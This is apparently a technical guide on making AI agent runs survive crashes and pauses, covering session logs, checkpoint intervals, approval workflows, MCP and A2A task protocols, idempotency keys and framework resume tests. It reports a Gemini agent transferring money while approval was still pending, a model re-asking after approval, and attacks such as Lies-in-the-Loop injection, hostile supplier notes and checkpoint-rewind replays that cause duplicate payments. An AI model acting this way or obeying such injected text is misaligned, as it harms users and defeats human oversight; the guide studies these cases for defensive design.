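2. The new harness calls `getSession` and receives events 1 to 7.
3. The last event is a tool result that the model hasn't answered yet. The harness builds the model's input from the log and calls Claude.
4. Claude asks to run the tests. The harness saves this request as event 8 with `emitEvent`.
5. The harness runs the tests with `execute` and saves the result as event 9. The sandbox never stopped, so the edit is still there.

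If the old harness had received Claude's reply but crashed before saving it, the new one would call Claude again. The second reply might be different, but no tool would have run yet, so the only loss would be the cost of a model call. A crash between events 6 and 7 is worse because the log would have a request without a result, so it wouldn't show whether the edit had happened. That would matter far more if the request were a payment.

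The new harness reads the log and continues from the last event, whereas Temporal reruns the program from the beginning. A new version of the harness's code therefore doesn't have to make the same requests as the old version did. This suits Anthropic, which expects to keep changing its harnesses. An earlier harness reset the context window because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as the window filled up. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became unnecessary.

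A failed sandbox is harder to replace than a failed harness. The harness reports the failure to Claude as a tool error, and if Claude retries, `provision` can set up a new container. But a standard recipe produces a fresh copy of the project, not the files as they were at event 7. Unless the agent had pushed its changes or the disk had been saved some other way, the agent has to make the edits again. The session log helps because it contains the original requests.

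The separation also protects credentials. In the old design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the access tokens, so an attacker who could influence Claude could steal them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic now uses a repository's token while setting up the sandbox and connects the token to Git there, so the agent can push and pull without handling it. Tokens for other services stay in a vault. When Claude calls such a service, a proxy fetches the token and makes the request. Neither the harness nor the sandbox receives the token, so it can't end up in a snapshot of the sandbox.

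Sessions also started faster. Previously, every session had to wait for a container, even if it never used one. Now the model can start as soon as the service has read the log, and the harness requests a container only when the agent needs it. This shortened the time to first token, which is the wait between accepting work and producing the first piece of a response. Anthropic reports that the median fell by roughly 60% and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. It doesn't give the times in seconds or any figures for lost sessions, although lost sessions were a main reason for the change.

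### When each design fits

A machine snapshot is best when the running processes are valuable and hard to recreate, such as a debugger paused at a rare error or an index that takes 20 minutes to load. It also works with an agent whose code the team can't change. If a setup script can rebuild the environment, saving only the files takes less storage and is usually enough.

Framework checkpoints suit an agent that works mostly with text, such as one that reads a support ticket, drafts a reply and waits for approval. The framework saves almost everything such an agent needs. A coding agent also needs a way to save its files.

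Durable execution is worth the extra discipline when a run makes many calls to unreliable services and has timers that must not be lost. A team that changes its harness every week may prefer to restart from a log, as Anthropic does, because it then doesn't have to keep old and new versions of a workflow compatible.

The online shop could get by with storing the session log in a database, having the agent commit and push its work to its own branch at the end of each turn, and using the setup script for everything else. The log should include each commit's identifier. Then, if the harness restores the files from event 40 while the log continues to event 55, it can work out which edits are missing and list them in the model's input.

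### How often to save

Saving often takes time, while saving rarely means repeating more work after a crash. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out the best compromise for mainframe jobs in 1974. If δ is the time it takes to save a snapshot and *M* is the mean time between failures, the best interval τ is approximately

τ = √(2δ*M*).

The formula comes from minimizing the time spent on snapshots and repeated work. Snapshots take up a fraction δ/τ of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so the run must repeat τ/2 of work. With one failure every *M*, this takes up a further fraction τ/(2*M*). The sum of the two fractions is smallest when they are equal, and solving δ/τ = τ/(2*M*) gives the formula. Young derived it from a fuller model in which failures occur at random at a constant rate.

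If a snapshot takes 5 seconds and failures are 10 hours apart, the best interval between snapshots is √(2 × 5 × 36,000) = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes. Over those 10 hours, snapshots take 5 minutes and repeated work takes another 5. Saving every minute would raise the total to about 50 minutes, and saving every hour to about 31. The interval doesn't need to be exact, since choosing 5 or 20 minutes would add only two and a half minutes to the total.

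Daly later added the restart time, *R*, which changes the approximation to √(2δ(*M* + *R*)), according to *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015), a summary of his paper. With a restart time of five minutes, the interval in the example grows by less than three seconds. Both formulas assume that the interval is much shorter than the time between failures.

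For agents, the result is better treated as an upper limit. A mainframe job does the same work again after a crash, but an agent may take a different path, pay for its model calls a second time and repeat an action that an outside service has already carried out. Young also noted that real failures tend to cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. The formula covers only working time, so before a long wait the harness should save everything, even if the last snapshot is recent.

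The formula also helps explain why many systems log every event but copy the machine much less often. If adding an event to the log takes 10 milliseconds, the best interval in the same example is about 27 seconds, roughly the length of one step for many agents.

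## Pausing for a reply, an approval or an outside event

At 10:20 on Tuesday, the shop's agent asks permission to run a database migration, and the developer approves it at 14:00. A saved log and saved files preserve the morning's work, but the harness also has to record what the agent is waiting for and which events will end the wait, so that the approval reaches the right run.

### From the request to the answer

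A pause for approval has five steps.

1. The agent names what it needs. It calls a tool such as `request_approval` with the exact command, the database it affects and the reason. The harness can store and compare a structured request like this more reliably than a question in ordinary prose.
2. The harness stores the pending action under its own identifier. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software that agents use, the stored copy includes the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment.
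3. The harness registers what will wake the run. Here that is the developer's reply, a timer for a reminder and another for the deadline. It sends the request only after this, because a very quick reply would otherwise refer to a request that the harness can't find.
4. The harness releases the machine.
5. At 14:00 the developer clicks "approve". The service that receives the click checks who sent it, looks up the identifier, marks the request as answered and cancels the timers. It then starts the harness, which adds the answer to the session log as a new event.

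For the migration, the stored request might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `approval-17` |
| Action | Run `add_second_address.sql` on the shop's database |
| Hash of the file | `9c4e…` |
| Must still be true | Nobody has changed the customer table since 10:20 |
| Who may answer | The developer or the team lead |
| Reminder | Tuesday 12:20 |
| Deadline | Wednesday 10:20 |
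| If nobody answers | Don't run the migration |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend much the same fields, with the example of an agent requesting approval to publish a make-up quiz for one student. The slides reject "Approve deployment" as too vague, because the person has to approve the exact effect.

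*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that pause a running agent to ask for approval. Some let the person only approve or reject the action, while LangChain's tools also let them edit its parameters. After an edit, the harness has to replace the stored action with the edited one, or it will run the original.

Once the developer approves, the harness can run the stored action itself or tell the model to make the call again. *Agent-First Tool API* runs the stored action, so the parameters can't change during the wait. Repeating the call lets the model reconsider based on what else has happened, but the harness then has to check that the new call matches the approved one.

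### Checking for an answer or being woken by it

If the outside service can send a webhook, the run can sleep until the event arrives. In Cloudflare's example of a 20-minute test pipeline, the agent supplies a callback URL containing the task's identifier, so it can match the result to the task.

Some services can't send webhooks, so the agent has to poll them, or check repeatedly. Cloudflare's example for a video service checks after one minute, then waits a little longer after each attempt, up to 10 minutes. A 20-minute job would need seven checks, and the agent would detect the result two minutes late. On the same schedule, the migration approval would need 28 checks and be detected six minutes late. These checks take little compute if ordinary code runs them, but calling the model for each one would be wasteful.

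Cloudflare's polling code doesn't limit the number of attempts, so it would keep checking a job that never finishes. Genkit, a framework for building agents, describes a partial remedy in its *Background execution* documentation. The process doing the work regularly updates a timestamp called a heartbeat, and if the updates stop, the framework reports the job as expired. This detects a process that has died but not one that is stuck and still updating its heartbeat, so the harness also needs a deadline.

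The safest arrangement is a webhook with an occasional poll as a backup, because webhooks can get lost. For the migration, polling once an hour would be enough.

### Continuing with other work

A blocking question stops the whole run, while a non-blocking one stops only the work that depends on the answer. In *Agent-First Tool API*, a call that needs approval immediately returns a notice with an identifier for the pending request. The agent can then do something else and learn the person's decision from a later event.

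While the migration is waiting for approval, the shop's agent could build the address form and write tests that don't touch the new table. But it mustn't edit the migration file, because the developer is reviewing that version. If it finds a mistake in the file, it should withdraw the request and send a new one.

Non-blocking questions are harder to manage because the harness has to track several open requests and the model has to track which parts of its work are provisional. For a 15-minute job at the end of a run, blocking is simpler and loses little time.

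### Support in current protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) explains how MCP handles slow tools. When the client, which is the agent's side, calls a tool on a server, the server can return a task identifier instead of making the client wait for the result. The client then polls for the task's status. If the tool needs an answer from a person, the status changes to `input_required` and the questions come with it. The client sends the answers in a separate message and goes back to polling.

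In the November 2025 version, the client had to stop polling and hold a connection open to receive such a question, which Vaswani says defeated the purpose of tasks. The July 2026 version removed this requirement. It also moved Tasks out of the protocol's experimental core and into an official extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client and server can use tasks only if both support the extension. Anthropic was rolling out support for the new version across its products at the time, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

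MCP doesn't yet let a server notify a client by webhook, though its roadmap lists this as future work. The client has to poll or keep a stream open for notifications, so a harness that releases its machine needs its own timer to resume polling. It also has to track the task's lifetime, because the server may delete the task when that expires. An example in MCP's *Tasks* sets the lifetime to one hour, which would be too short for the migration approval. The server can change the lifetime while the task exists, and should extend it when the task is waiting for a person's answer.

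Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents give work to each other, is better suited to a sleeping client. Its 2025 specification already defined push notifications, web requests that the server sends to an address the client supplies. A server typically sends one when a task ends, needs input or needs authorization, according to *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*. The client checks that the notification is genuine, then fetches the full task.

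Push notifications remain optional in version 1 of the protocol, as Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* shows. Each agent publishes a card that lists its capabilities, and an example card from the Agentic AI Foundation has push notifications turned off. The client should therefore read the card before pausing to wait for a notification.

Model providers offer something similar for a single slow response. With OpenAI's background mode, the harness requests a response, disconnects, and either polls for it later or waits for a webhook event. The event contains the response's identifier, which the harness uses to fetch the text after verifying the event's signature. OpenAI expects the receiving server to confirm delivery within a few seconds. As with the webhooks that start a run, the server should ignore repeated events. Microsoft offers the same mechanism on Azure.

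This covers only waiting for the model, so the harness still has to manage the wait for a person to approve the migration. For customers who have arranged for OpenAI to keep no data, OpenAI stores a background response for only about 10 minutes. If their harness misses the webhook and next polls after an hour, the response will probably be gone.

### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes someone's attention and may delay the result. If *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *C* the cost of correcting it, *A* the cost of the person's attention and *D* the cost of the delay, the agent should ask when

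*p* × *C* > *A* + *D*.

Suppose an agent's guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess would cause three hours of rework. The expected rework from guessing is 18 minutes. Asking takes 5 minutes of the developer's attention and delays the work by four hours. If the team counts each hour of delay as equivalent to 2 minutes of work, the delay adds 8 minutes, for a total of 13. The agent should therefore ask. Under these assumptions, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 7%.

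Batching questions saves time because they share one wait. Three such questions take 39 minutes if the agent asks them one after another, but only 23 if it asks them together (15 of attention and 8 of delay). Asking them is then worthwhile if each has at least about a 4% chance of error. To batch its questions, the agent has to look for them early, before it has built half the feature.

Continuing with other work shortens the delay by at most the time that work takes. If the agent has an hour of independent work left, the four-hour wait adds three hours to the run, and the total for the question falls from 13 minutes to 11. If it has four hours left, the total is just the 5 minutes of attention. The invented run has 100 minutes of work spread over almost two days, so batching would help it more.

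The agent can also continue on its best guess while it waits, if the guess is easy to undo. Suppose a wrong guess takes only 30 minutes to correct when the answer arrives before anyone has built on the guess. Asking and continuing then takes 5 minutes of attention plus a 10% chance of losing 38 minutes to the correction and the delay, or about 9 minutes on average.

Whether the agent should ask depends heavily on how the team values delay. Monday's question about old orders waited 17 hours and 15 minutes. With each hour of delay counted as 2 minutes, the total for asking was almost 40 minutes, so with the same 10% risk the agent should have guessed. But nobody would have looked at the result overnight. If only the hours from 9:00 to 17:00 count, the wait was 75 minutes and the total was 7.5 minutes, so the agent was right to ask.

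For the migration, even a small risk can justify asking for approval. A 1% chance of 40 hours of repairs is an expected loss of 24 minutes, while the approval took about 12. But this assumes the developer would notice a bad migration. If the developer would catch only half of them, the approval saves an average of 12 minutes, about as much time as it took. A clearer request can raise that share with less effort than adding a second approver.

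*p* is the hardest number to estimate, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may also be too confident in its guess, so teams shouldn't leave every decision to the agent's estimate. The harness can require approval every time for actions that are hard to undo, such as migrations, payments and messages to customers.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Agents sometimes ask for confirmation again after a person has answered. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested what models did after a person approved or denied an action. The models carried out none of the 300 denied actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In at least four of the seven failures, the model asked for confirmation again. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one item and then asked about a second that the person had already approved. It had a better reason to ask in another case,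 where it had found a price difference in an exchange.

In a larger set of 3,300 approved actions, the models left only 68 (2%) unfinished, and GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for 44 of those. But a repeated question can delay a background run much longer than a chat. If the shop's agent had asked about the migration again at 17:00, it might have waited another night for a reply.

The opposite mistake is to ask and then not wait. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on simulated banking work, including a task in which the agent needs a manager's approval to transfer money. In one attempt, Google's Gemini had approval for $43,650 and then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800. It requested a new approval, saw that the request was still pending and transferred the larger sum anyway. The manager approved that sum about three minutes later, but the attempt still scored zero. In another attempt,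 Gemini waited for the approval and received full marks.

One attempt is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why an instruction to wait is a weak safeguard. A harness that withheld the payment credential until the manager had approved the exact amount would have blocked the transfer.

The two tests also don't show whether an agent would notice on its own that a task is unclear, as the shop's agent did on Monday. *Bank-World* makes approval a rule of the task, and *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* measures what happens after the person has replied. A team can test this on its own finished tasks by removing one important requirement from some of them, leaving the others complete, and counting how often the agent asks in each group. If it asks equally often in both, it isn't recognising what is missing.

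### No reply, or two different ones

Some requests never get a reply, because the developer is on holiday or the message went to a channel that nobody reads. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that treats a request as denied if nobody answers in time, and its record doesn't attribute the denial to anyone. Denial is the right default for an action that could do damage. The record matters too, because the agent should look for another approach after a refusal, whereas after a timeout it can finish whatever doesn't depend on the migration and report that the migration hasn't run.

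A clarifying question needs a different default, since "denied" doesn't answer a question like "Should old orders keep their address?" The agent should say in the question what it will do if nobody replies, and choose the option that is easiest to undo. For example, it could write, "If I hear nothing by 10:00, I will keep the old address on old orders."

A reminder should come well before the deadline and go to a second person if the first is away. Timers should count only working hours, because a four-hour deadline on a request sent at 16:25 would otherwise pass at 20:25, before anyone had a fair chance to answer.

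Two people may also give different answers to the same question. In MCP, each question in a task has a key that the server can't reuse, and servers are supposed to ignore answers to questions that have already been answered or replaced by a newer question. In effect, the first answer counts. This works well when someone double-clicks, but it can cause problems when people disagree. If the developer approves the migration at 14:00 and the team lead rejects it at 14:01, the system would discard the team lead's more careful answer.

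For risky actions, a better rule is that a refusal from any authorised person stops the action if it hasn't started. For ordinary questions, the request should name one person who decides. In either case, the harness should tell anyone whose answer had no effect, or they will assume the agent followed it.

A refusal that arrives after a task has started may not stop it. Cancelling a task in MCP only asks the server to stop it, and the server may finish it anyway. The harness therefore has to check the outcome before reporting that the migration didn't run.

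### When the action isn't the one shown

An approval gives little protection if the agent writes the description the person sees. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which hostile text leads the agent to describe a dangerous command as harmless. In one example, the person sees "Apply the recommended editor settings" while the real command downloads and runs a stranger's code. The action can also change after the person approves it and before it runs.

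Weng's remedy is a separate program between the agent and the machine. It determines a command's effects from the command itself and shows them to the person. When the person approves, the program stores a hash of the exact action. It computes the hash again before execution and stops if the hash has changed. In the migration example, changing one line of the file after 10:20 would invalidate the approval.

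The prototype blocked all three swaps that Weng tried, which he presents as a check that the code works. The protection relies on the assumption that the agent has no other way to act, which the prototype does not enforce. *Guarded Commits* (2026) makes the same point about merging code. If the agent has the credential for merging, it can call the code host directly and bypass the approval.

Describing commands truthfully was harder than comparing hashes. Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It flagged 90% of them, and the ones it missed all involved programs on its list of trusted tools. It also marked 87% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce the needless warnings but let more misuse through. A person who gets a warning for almost every command will soon stop reading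 the warnings, so the method looks more practical for a few well-defined actions, such as migrations, than for every command an agent types.

### When the facts have changed

A matching hash doesn't guarantee the same effect. Suppose the migration file also deletes addresses that belong to no customer. At 10:20 there are 40 of these. At 13:00 a colleague's faulty import leaves another 6,000 addresses without a customer. At 14:00 the file is identical, but running it would delete 6,040 addresses.

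*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. Its proposed system, EffectGuard, does a trial run to see what the action would change and asks the person to approve those changes. Just before running the action for real, it checks that the effects don't go beyond what the person approved. In tests with 1,377 actions proposed by language models, approval of the tool, the session or the arguments allowed unsafe, broader effects in 7.8% of cases, while EffectGuard allowed none. Refusing to act whenever the data had changed was equally safe, but it also blocked harmless actions.

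The 7.8% comes from four controlled settings built to study this problem, so it doesn't measure how often stale consent occurs in practice. The method also needs a reliable trial run, which is possible for a database change but often not for an email or a payment to another company.

An approval can list conditions that must hold. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system whose approvals name the objects the agent may change, the changes it may make and what must stay the same. Each approval is tied to the state before execution and can be used only once. For a request to cancel the unshipped items in an order, the approval would specify the items to cancel and the refund, and require that the shipped items stay unchanged.

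Existing products offer part of this. According to *Guarded Commits*, GitHub's approval gates are tied to the state of the code changes but not to a fixed copy of the evidence the reviewer saw. If a reviewer approves a change because its tests passed, the approval could therefore still stand after a later test run fails.

Every approval should also expire, after a period that depends on how quickly the facts behind it change. A price may stay the same for only minutes, while the structure of a customer table may stay the same for days. For the shop, the migration approval could lapse after two hours, or sooner if someone changes the customer table. If it lapses, the new request should show what has changed so that the developer doesn't have to review everything again.

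Checking actions one at a time still misses some harm. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile instructions in a supplier's note divert the agent, and it later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The request looks acceptable because the recipient is right and sending a report is part of the job. To spot the problem, the approver needs to know where the file's contents came from and what the user originally allowed. The paper proposes taking that history from a trusted record of tool calls and files instead of from the agent's own account.

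## Resuming without repeating or losing outside actions

Because restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent did outside the sandbox, an email stays sent and a payment stays paid. The restored agent may also have no record of either. Even a perfectly restored checkpoint can therefore be unsafe to continue from, as Wu and colleagues conclude in *Safe to Resume?*

### The output-commit problem

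This difficulty is much older than language models. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as a case of the output-commit problem from research on distributed systems. A program that returns to an old checkpoint can undo changes to its own memory, but it can't take back output that has left the system. A cash machine, for example, can't recover notes that a customer has already taken. The classic remedy is to save the decision to release the output before releasing it, so that recovery never goes back to a point before the decision. After a crash, the cash machine's saved record then shows that it was going to release the notes, but may not show whether they came out.

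Suppose the shop has another agent that pays suppliers, and it has to pay $800 for invoice 2207.

1. The harness saves the model's payment request as event 41.
2. It sends the request to the bank.
3. The bank accepts the request and moves the money.
4. The harness crashes before it can save the bank's reply as event 42.

When the harness restarts, the log ends at event 41. The log would look the same if the harness had crashed before sending the request, or if the bank had refused the payment. What happens next depends on which guarantee the harness gives.

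| Guarantee | After the crash, the harness | If the bank had paid | If the bank hadn't paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most once | Never resends | One payment | No payment |
| At least once | Resends until it gets a reply | Two payments | One payment |
| Exactly once in effect | Resends with the same idempotency key | One payment | One payment |

The last guarantee holds only "in effect", because the request may reach the bank twice. The bank recognises the key the second time and returns its earlier reply without moving any money. This requires the bank to save the key and the payment together, so that neither is ever saved without the other.

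Durable execution still requires an idempotency key for outside effects. Khan points out that Temporal runs its activities at least once and leaves the developer to supply the key. In Temporal's pizza example, a worker could send the bill and crash before reporting it. The server would then request that the bill be sent again.

### When the model writes the request again

An idempotency key helps only if the retry carries the same key. It does when the harness resends event 41 from its log. But if recovery goes back to a checkpoint before event 41 and the harness asks the model again what to do, the model may write a slightly different request, which may carry a different key. Zheng and colleagues note that a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to make it repeatable, because of rounding differences in the graphics chips.

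In their main example, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a random reference number and completes the transfer. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the repeated request as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Both payments look legitimate in the bank's records, and Bob can cause another crash to get a third.

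Zheng and colleagues tested this by running Claude Code's restore feature with the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but a test with one model and a simulated bank can't show how common they are in practice. The agent also chose its own reference number, which a well-built harness wouldn't allow.

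The harness should create the key from something that stays the same when the model rewrites the request. A key such as `invoice-2207-payment-1` stays the same if the model rewords the payment's description, whereas a hash of the whole request would change. The final number distinguishes a second instalment from a retry of the first. If the model changes the amount to $750 on a retry, a bank that compares requests with the same key can reject the new one. Keys may also expire, so a service that keeps them for only a day won't recognise a retry from a run that resumes after a weekend.

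Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission the agent has already used. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data by issuing a single-use token. The agent deletes the data. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to use the same token to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the token was genuine, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used tokens.

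Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems with side effects, including repeated emails and charges, in all of them. None enforced exactly-once execution of tool calls. The reports are mostly users' bug reports, so they show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

### Replaying an action or starting a new branch

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a protective program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. The model must ignore details that vary between attempts, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that show what the call is meant to do, such as the amount and the recipient.

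If the agent asks again to send Bob $500, ACRFence returns the recorded reply and sends nothing to the bank. If the agent asks to pay Carol instead, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier payment and requires an explicit new branch before work continues. It also warns the agent before a call that would reuse an approval that has already been used.

The distinction is useful because an agent restored after a crash should get the old result, while one deliberately trying something else may need a new action. But Zheng and colleagues tested only the attacks and haven't built ACRFence. The model that compares the calls could miss a match, so that Bob gets paid twice, or find a false one, so that someone doesn't get paid at all. For payments, ordinary code that compares the invoice number, amount and recipient would be more predictable, but with a model, developers don't have to label the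 important fields of every tool.

Replay also requires a recorded reply. ACRFence can save the bank's reply if it keeps running when the harness crashes, but if both fail at once, the log may again contain a request without a reply.

### What frameworks do when they resume

Developers often assume that a framework with checkpoints won't repeat completed work. Khan's *Resume Means Resume* uses a contract with six properties to test that assumption.

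| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last saved state, or from an identical state rebuilt from the log |
| Effect exactly-once | Each outside action happens at most once on a branch |
| Fork determinism | A new branch follows the answer supplied for that branch |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save data that breaks its own format |
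| Consume-once | A question accepts only one reply, and a repeated reply has no effect |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved records always lead to the same choice of what to skip and what to rerun |

A framework that never resumed anything could satisfy most of these requirements, so the contract also requires that a run can eventually finish. The caller must also be able to mark a reply as either a retry or a request for a new branch. Khan proves that without such a mark, no framework can always satisfy both fork determinism and consume-once. Suppose two identical replies approve the shop's migration. The network may have repeated the message, in which case the second reply should do nothing. Or the developer may want to run the migration on a second branch too. Without the mark, the messages are the same in both cases, so the framework has no reliable way to choose the right response.

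Khan tested five frameworks in July 2026, using simple Python tasks in place of a language model so that a model's unpredictability couldn't explain the failures. In the most important tests, Khan counted the actions using a record kept outside the framework.

| Framework | Main result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Reran recorded work after a crash, gave a new branch the old branch's answer, saved invalid data silently, and let several processes use one approval |
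| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Reran completed steps after a restore, contrary to its documentation |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Reran the code before a wait in one of its two designs for human replies, as documented; the other design passed |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it repeated nothing |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Repeated nothing and rejected altered data, in a narrower set of tests |

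CrewAI's failure would be easy to miss. One step finished, the next one crashed, and after the restore CrewAI ran the finished step again. It also rebuilt its data from the initial values, so the final total matched that of a single run. Only the outside record showed that the action had happened twice. If that step charged a card, the customer would pay twice while the run's own data looked correct. A team that tests its recovery should therefore count the charges in the payment service's records.

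LangGraph can repeat an approved action if a second reply arrives while the approved step is still running. It ignores a second reply that arrives after the run has finished. When two processes resumed the same waiting run at the same moment, both carried out the approved action in all ten trials, whether the checkpoints were in SQLite or PostgreSQL. With 16 processes, one approval led to 16 actions every time. If the step waits 30 seconds for a model, another reply can start it again for about 30 seconds. This can easily happen in an event-driven agent if someone double-clicks "approve" and two workers each pick up one of the clicks.

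Khan has each process claim the approval in a shared database before it acts. The first version of this check ran when LangGraph saved the reply, and it rejected the second process only after that process had carried out the action. After Khan moved the check to the point where LangGraph reads the saved state, one approval led to one action in all ten trials on each database. Khan distributes the fix as an optional package. It is off by default because looking at a waiting run would also claim its approval, unless the caller marks the request as an inspection.

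Khan also killed the process while a run was waiting for a person's reply, in the three frameworks that support such waits. In each case the pending question survived, the earlier work didn't run again, and the approved action happened once. This is encouraging for runs that wait overnight. Most of the failures came from crashes during active work or from several replies to one question.

DBOS, a durable execution engine, passed all of Khan's tests on the same kind of workload. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to process a reply, which hardly matters after a wait of several hours. None of these tests used a real payment service. The results apply only to the versions tested, so a team should repeat the tests after each upgrade.

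### Recovering part of the work

Repeating an action can do damage inside the sandbox too. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes "a" to a file and then appends "b". If a restore brings back the finished file but the agent's memory from before it added the "b", the agent will append "b" again, and the file will contain "abb". Crab prevents this by storing the model's earlier replies. When the restored agent repeats an old request, Crab returns the stored reply and skips the finished command, until the agent has caught up.

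With one crash in each task, Crab recovered correctly every time. On a set of command-line tasks, restoring only the conversation worked in 8% to 13% of cases, and restoring the conversation and files worked in 28% to 42%. If a sandbox fails while a command is running, Crab can restore the sandbox and send the command again. This is fine for a command that edits a file, because the restored sandbox has no trace of the first attempt. But a command that pays an invoice could pay it twice, because restoring the sandbox doesn't undo the first payment. The tests wouldn't have detected a second payment, since they checked the state of the sandbox or the final code change.

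Rolling back one step is also hard when a later step has already used its result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks three people's calendars, proposes times and sends invitations. The calendar data then turn out to be out of date. The software can easily rerun the calendar check, but the invitations already sent may name a time that nobody would have proposed with up-to-date calendars.

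Their system, DART, allows a partial rollback only if it has identified the failed step, that step has a suitable checkpoint, no completed later step has used the output that would be discarded, and the rules for outside effects permit it. In a review of 47 attempted recoveries, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12. Yang and colleagues found no unsafe rollbacks among the 35 and no needless blocks among the 12. This is encouraging, but people had to define the steps and the rules for their effects in advance. DART also relies on a visible sign of failure, such as an error or a timeout, so it wouldn't detect an out-of-date calendar on its own.

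When DART blocks a rollback, it reruns the whole task, which Yang and colleagues call safe but wasteful. A full rerun keeps the steps consistent with each other but could send every invitation again, so even this cautious option needs protection against repeated actions.

### An order of work

The team should start by classifying every tool according to what the harness may do if a crash leaves the result unknown.

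| Class | Examples | After a crash with no recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up an order, read a file | Run it again |
| Reversible | Add a label, open a draft pull request | Check whether it happened, then repeat or undo it |
| Irreversible | Send an email, make a payment, delete the only copy of a file | Find out what happened before doing anything else |

A tool's name is often not enough to classify an action. In one set of Crab's recordings, 60.4% of tool calls were shell commands, which can do anything from listing files to contacting a bank, and their wording rarely shows what they will change. The best solution is to give payments and emails their own tools and keep their credentials where the shell can't access them. Classifying an action also requires knowing what it triggers. For example, adding a label is easy to undo unless the label has already started another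 agent.

Before each action that changes something outside the system, the harness should save a record containing the exact request, the idempotency key and the status "started". Like the run's remaining budget, this record has to be stored where a restore can't rewind it. The database that holds it should accept each key only once, so that if two workers try to start the same payment, one fails to create the record and stops. When the reply arrives, the harness adds it to the record.

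On resuming, the harness checks the record before it lets the model repeat the action. For invoice 2207, it would do the following:

1. If the record contains the bank's reply, give that reply to the model and don't contact the bank.
2. Otherwise, ask the bank whether it has a payment with this key or invoice number.
3. If the payment exists, save its details and continue.
4. If it doesn't, check that the approval is still valid, then resend the stored request with the same key.

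The key is still necessary in the last step. The bank may report no payment simply because it hasn't finished processing the first request.

The shop's migration allows a stronger check, because the action and its record can be in the same database. Many databases can change the customer table and add `add_second_address.sql` to a list of completed migrations in one transaction, so either both changes happen or neither does. After a crash, the harness only has to read the list to see whether the migration ran. It can rarely do this with a bank or an email provider, because it can't include its own log in their transactions.

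If a harmful action can't be undone, the remaining option is compensation, a new action that reduces the harm. Examples include requesting a refund for a duplicate payment, cancelling a meeting or sending a correction. Database researchers developed this approach in the 1980s with the "saga", a sequence of steps that each have a matching compensating action. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

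Compensation doesn't restore the earlier situation. The supplier may keep a fee, and people may have acted on the first email before they read the correction. The compensating action is also an outside action, so it needs its own record and key. Without them, a crash could lead to two refunds. Before compensating, the harness should confirm that the original action happened. Otherwise it might request a refund for a payment that was never made.

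### When the service offers no way to check

Some services accept no idempotency key and can't report whether they carried out a request. If the harness crashes after sending one of them a request but before the reply arrives, better checkpoints won't show whether the service acted on it. The team has to choose between the risk of repeating the action and the risk of leaving it undone.

If *q* is the chance that the action went through, *D* the cost of doing it twice and *L* the cost of not doing it, resending is better when

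(1 − *q*) × *L* > *q* × *D*,

or, equivalently, when *q* < *L*/(*L* + *D*).

Suppose that a missing delivery notice costs the shop $20 in complaints and a duplicate costs $1. The harness should resend the notice unless the first one is more than about 95% likely to have gone out. For the $800 invoice, suppose that paying late costs $10 and that the shop couldn't recover a duplicate payment. The harness should then resend the payment only if the chance that the bank has already paid is below about 1%. It will rarely have enough evidence to put the chance that low, so it should stop and ask someone to check the bank statement.

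The difficult cases are those where repeating the action and losing it are both serious mistakes, such as an urgent order for a medicine from a supplier whose system can't confirm orders. No setting in the harness makes such an action safe to automate. The supplier could solve the problem by accepting a key that identifies repeated orders or by adding a way to look up orders. Until then, a person has to call the supplier, and the agent should tell them that the order may already have gone through. If it reports only that the order failed, they will probably place it again.

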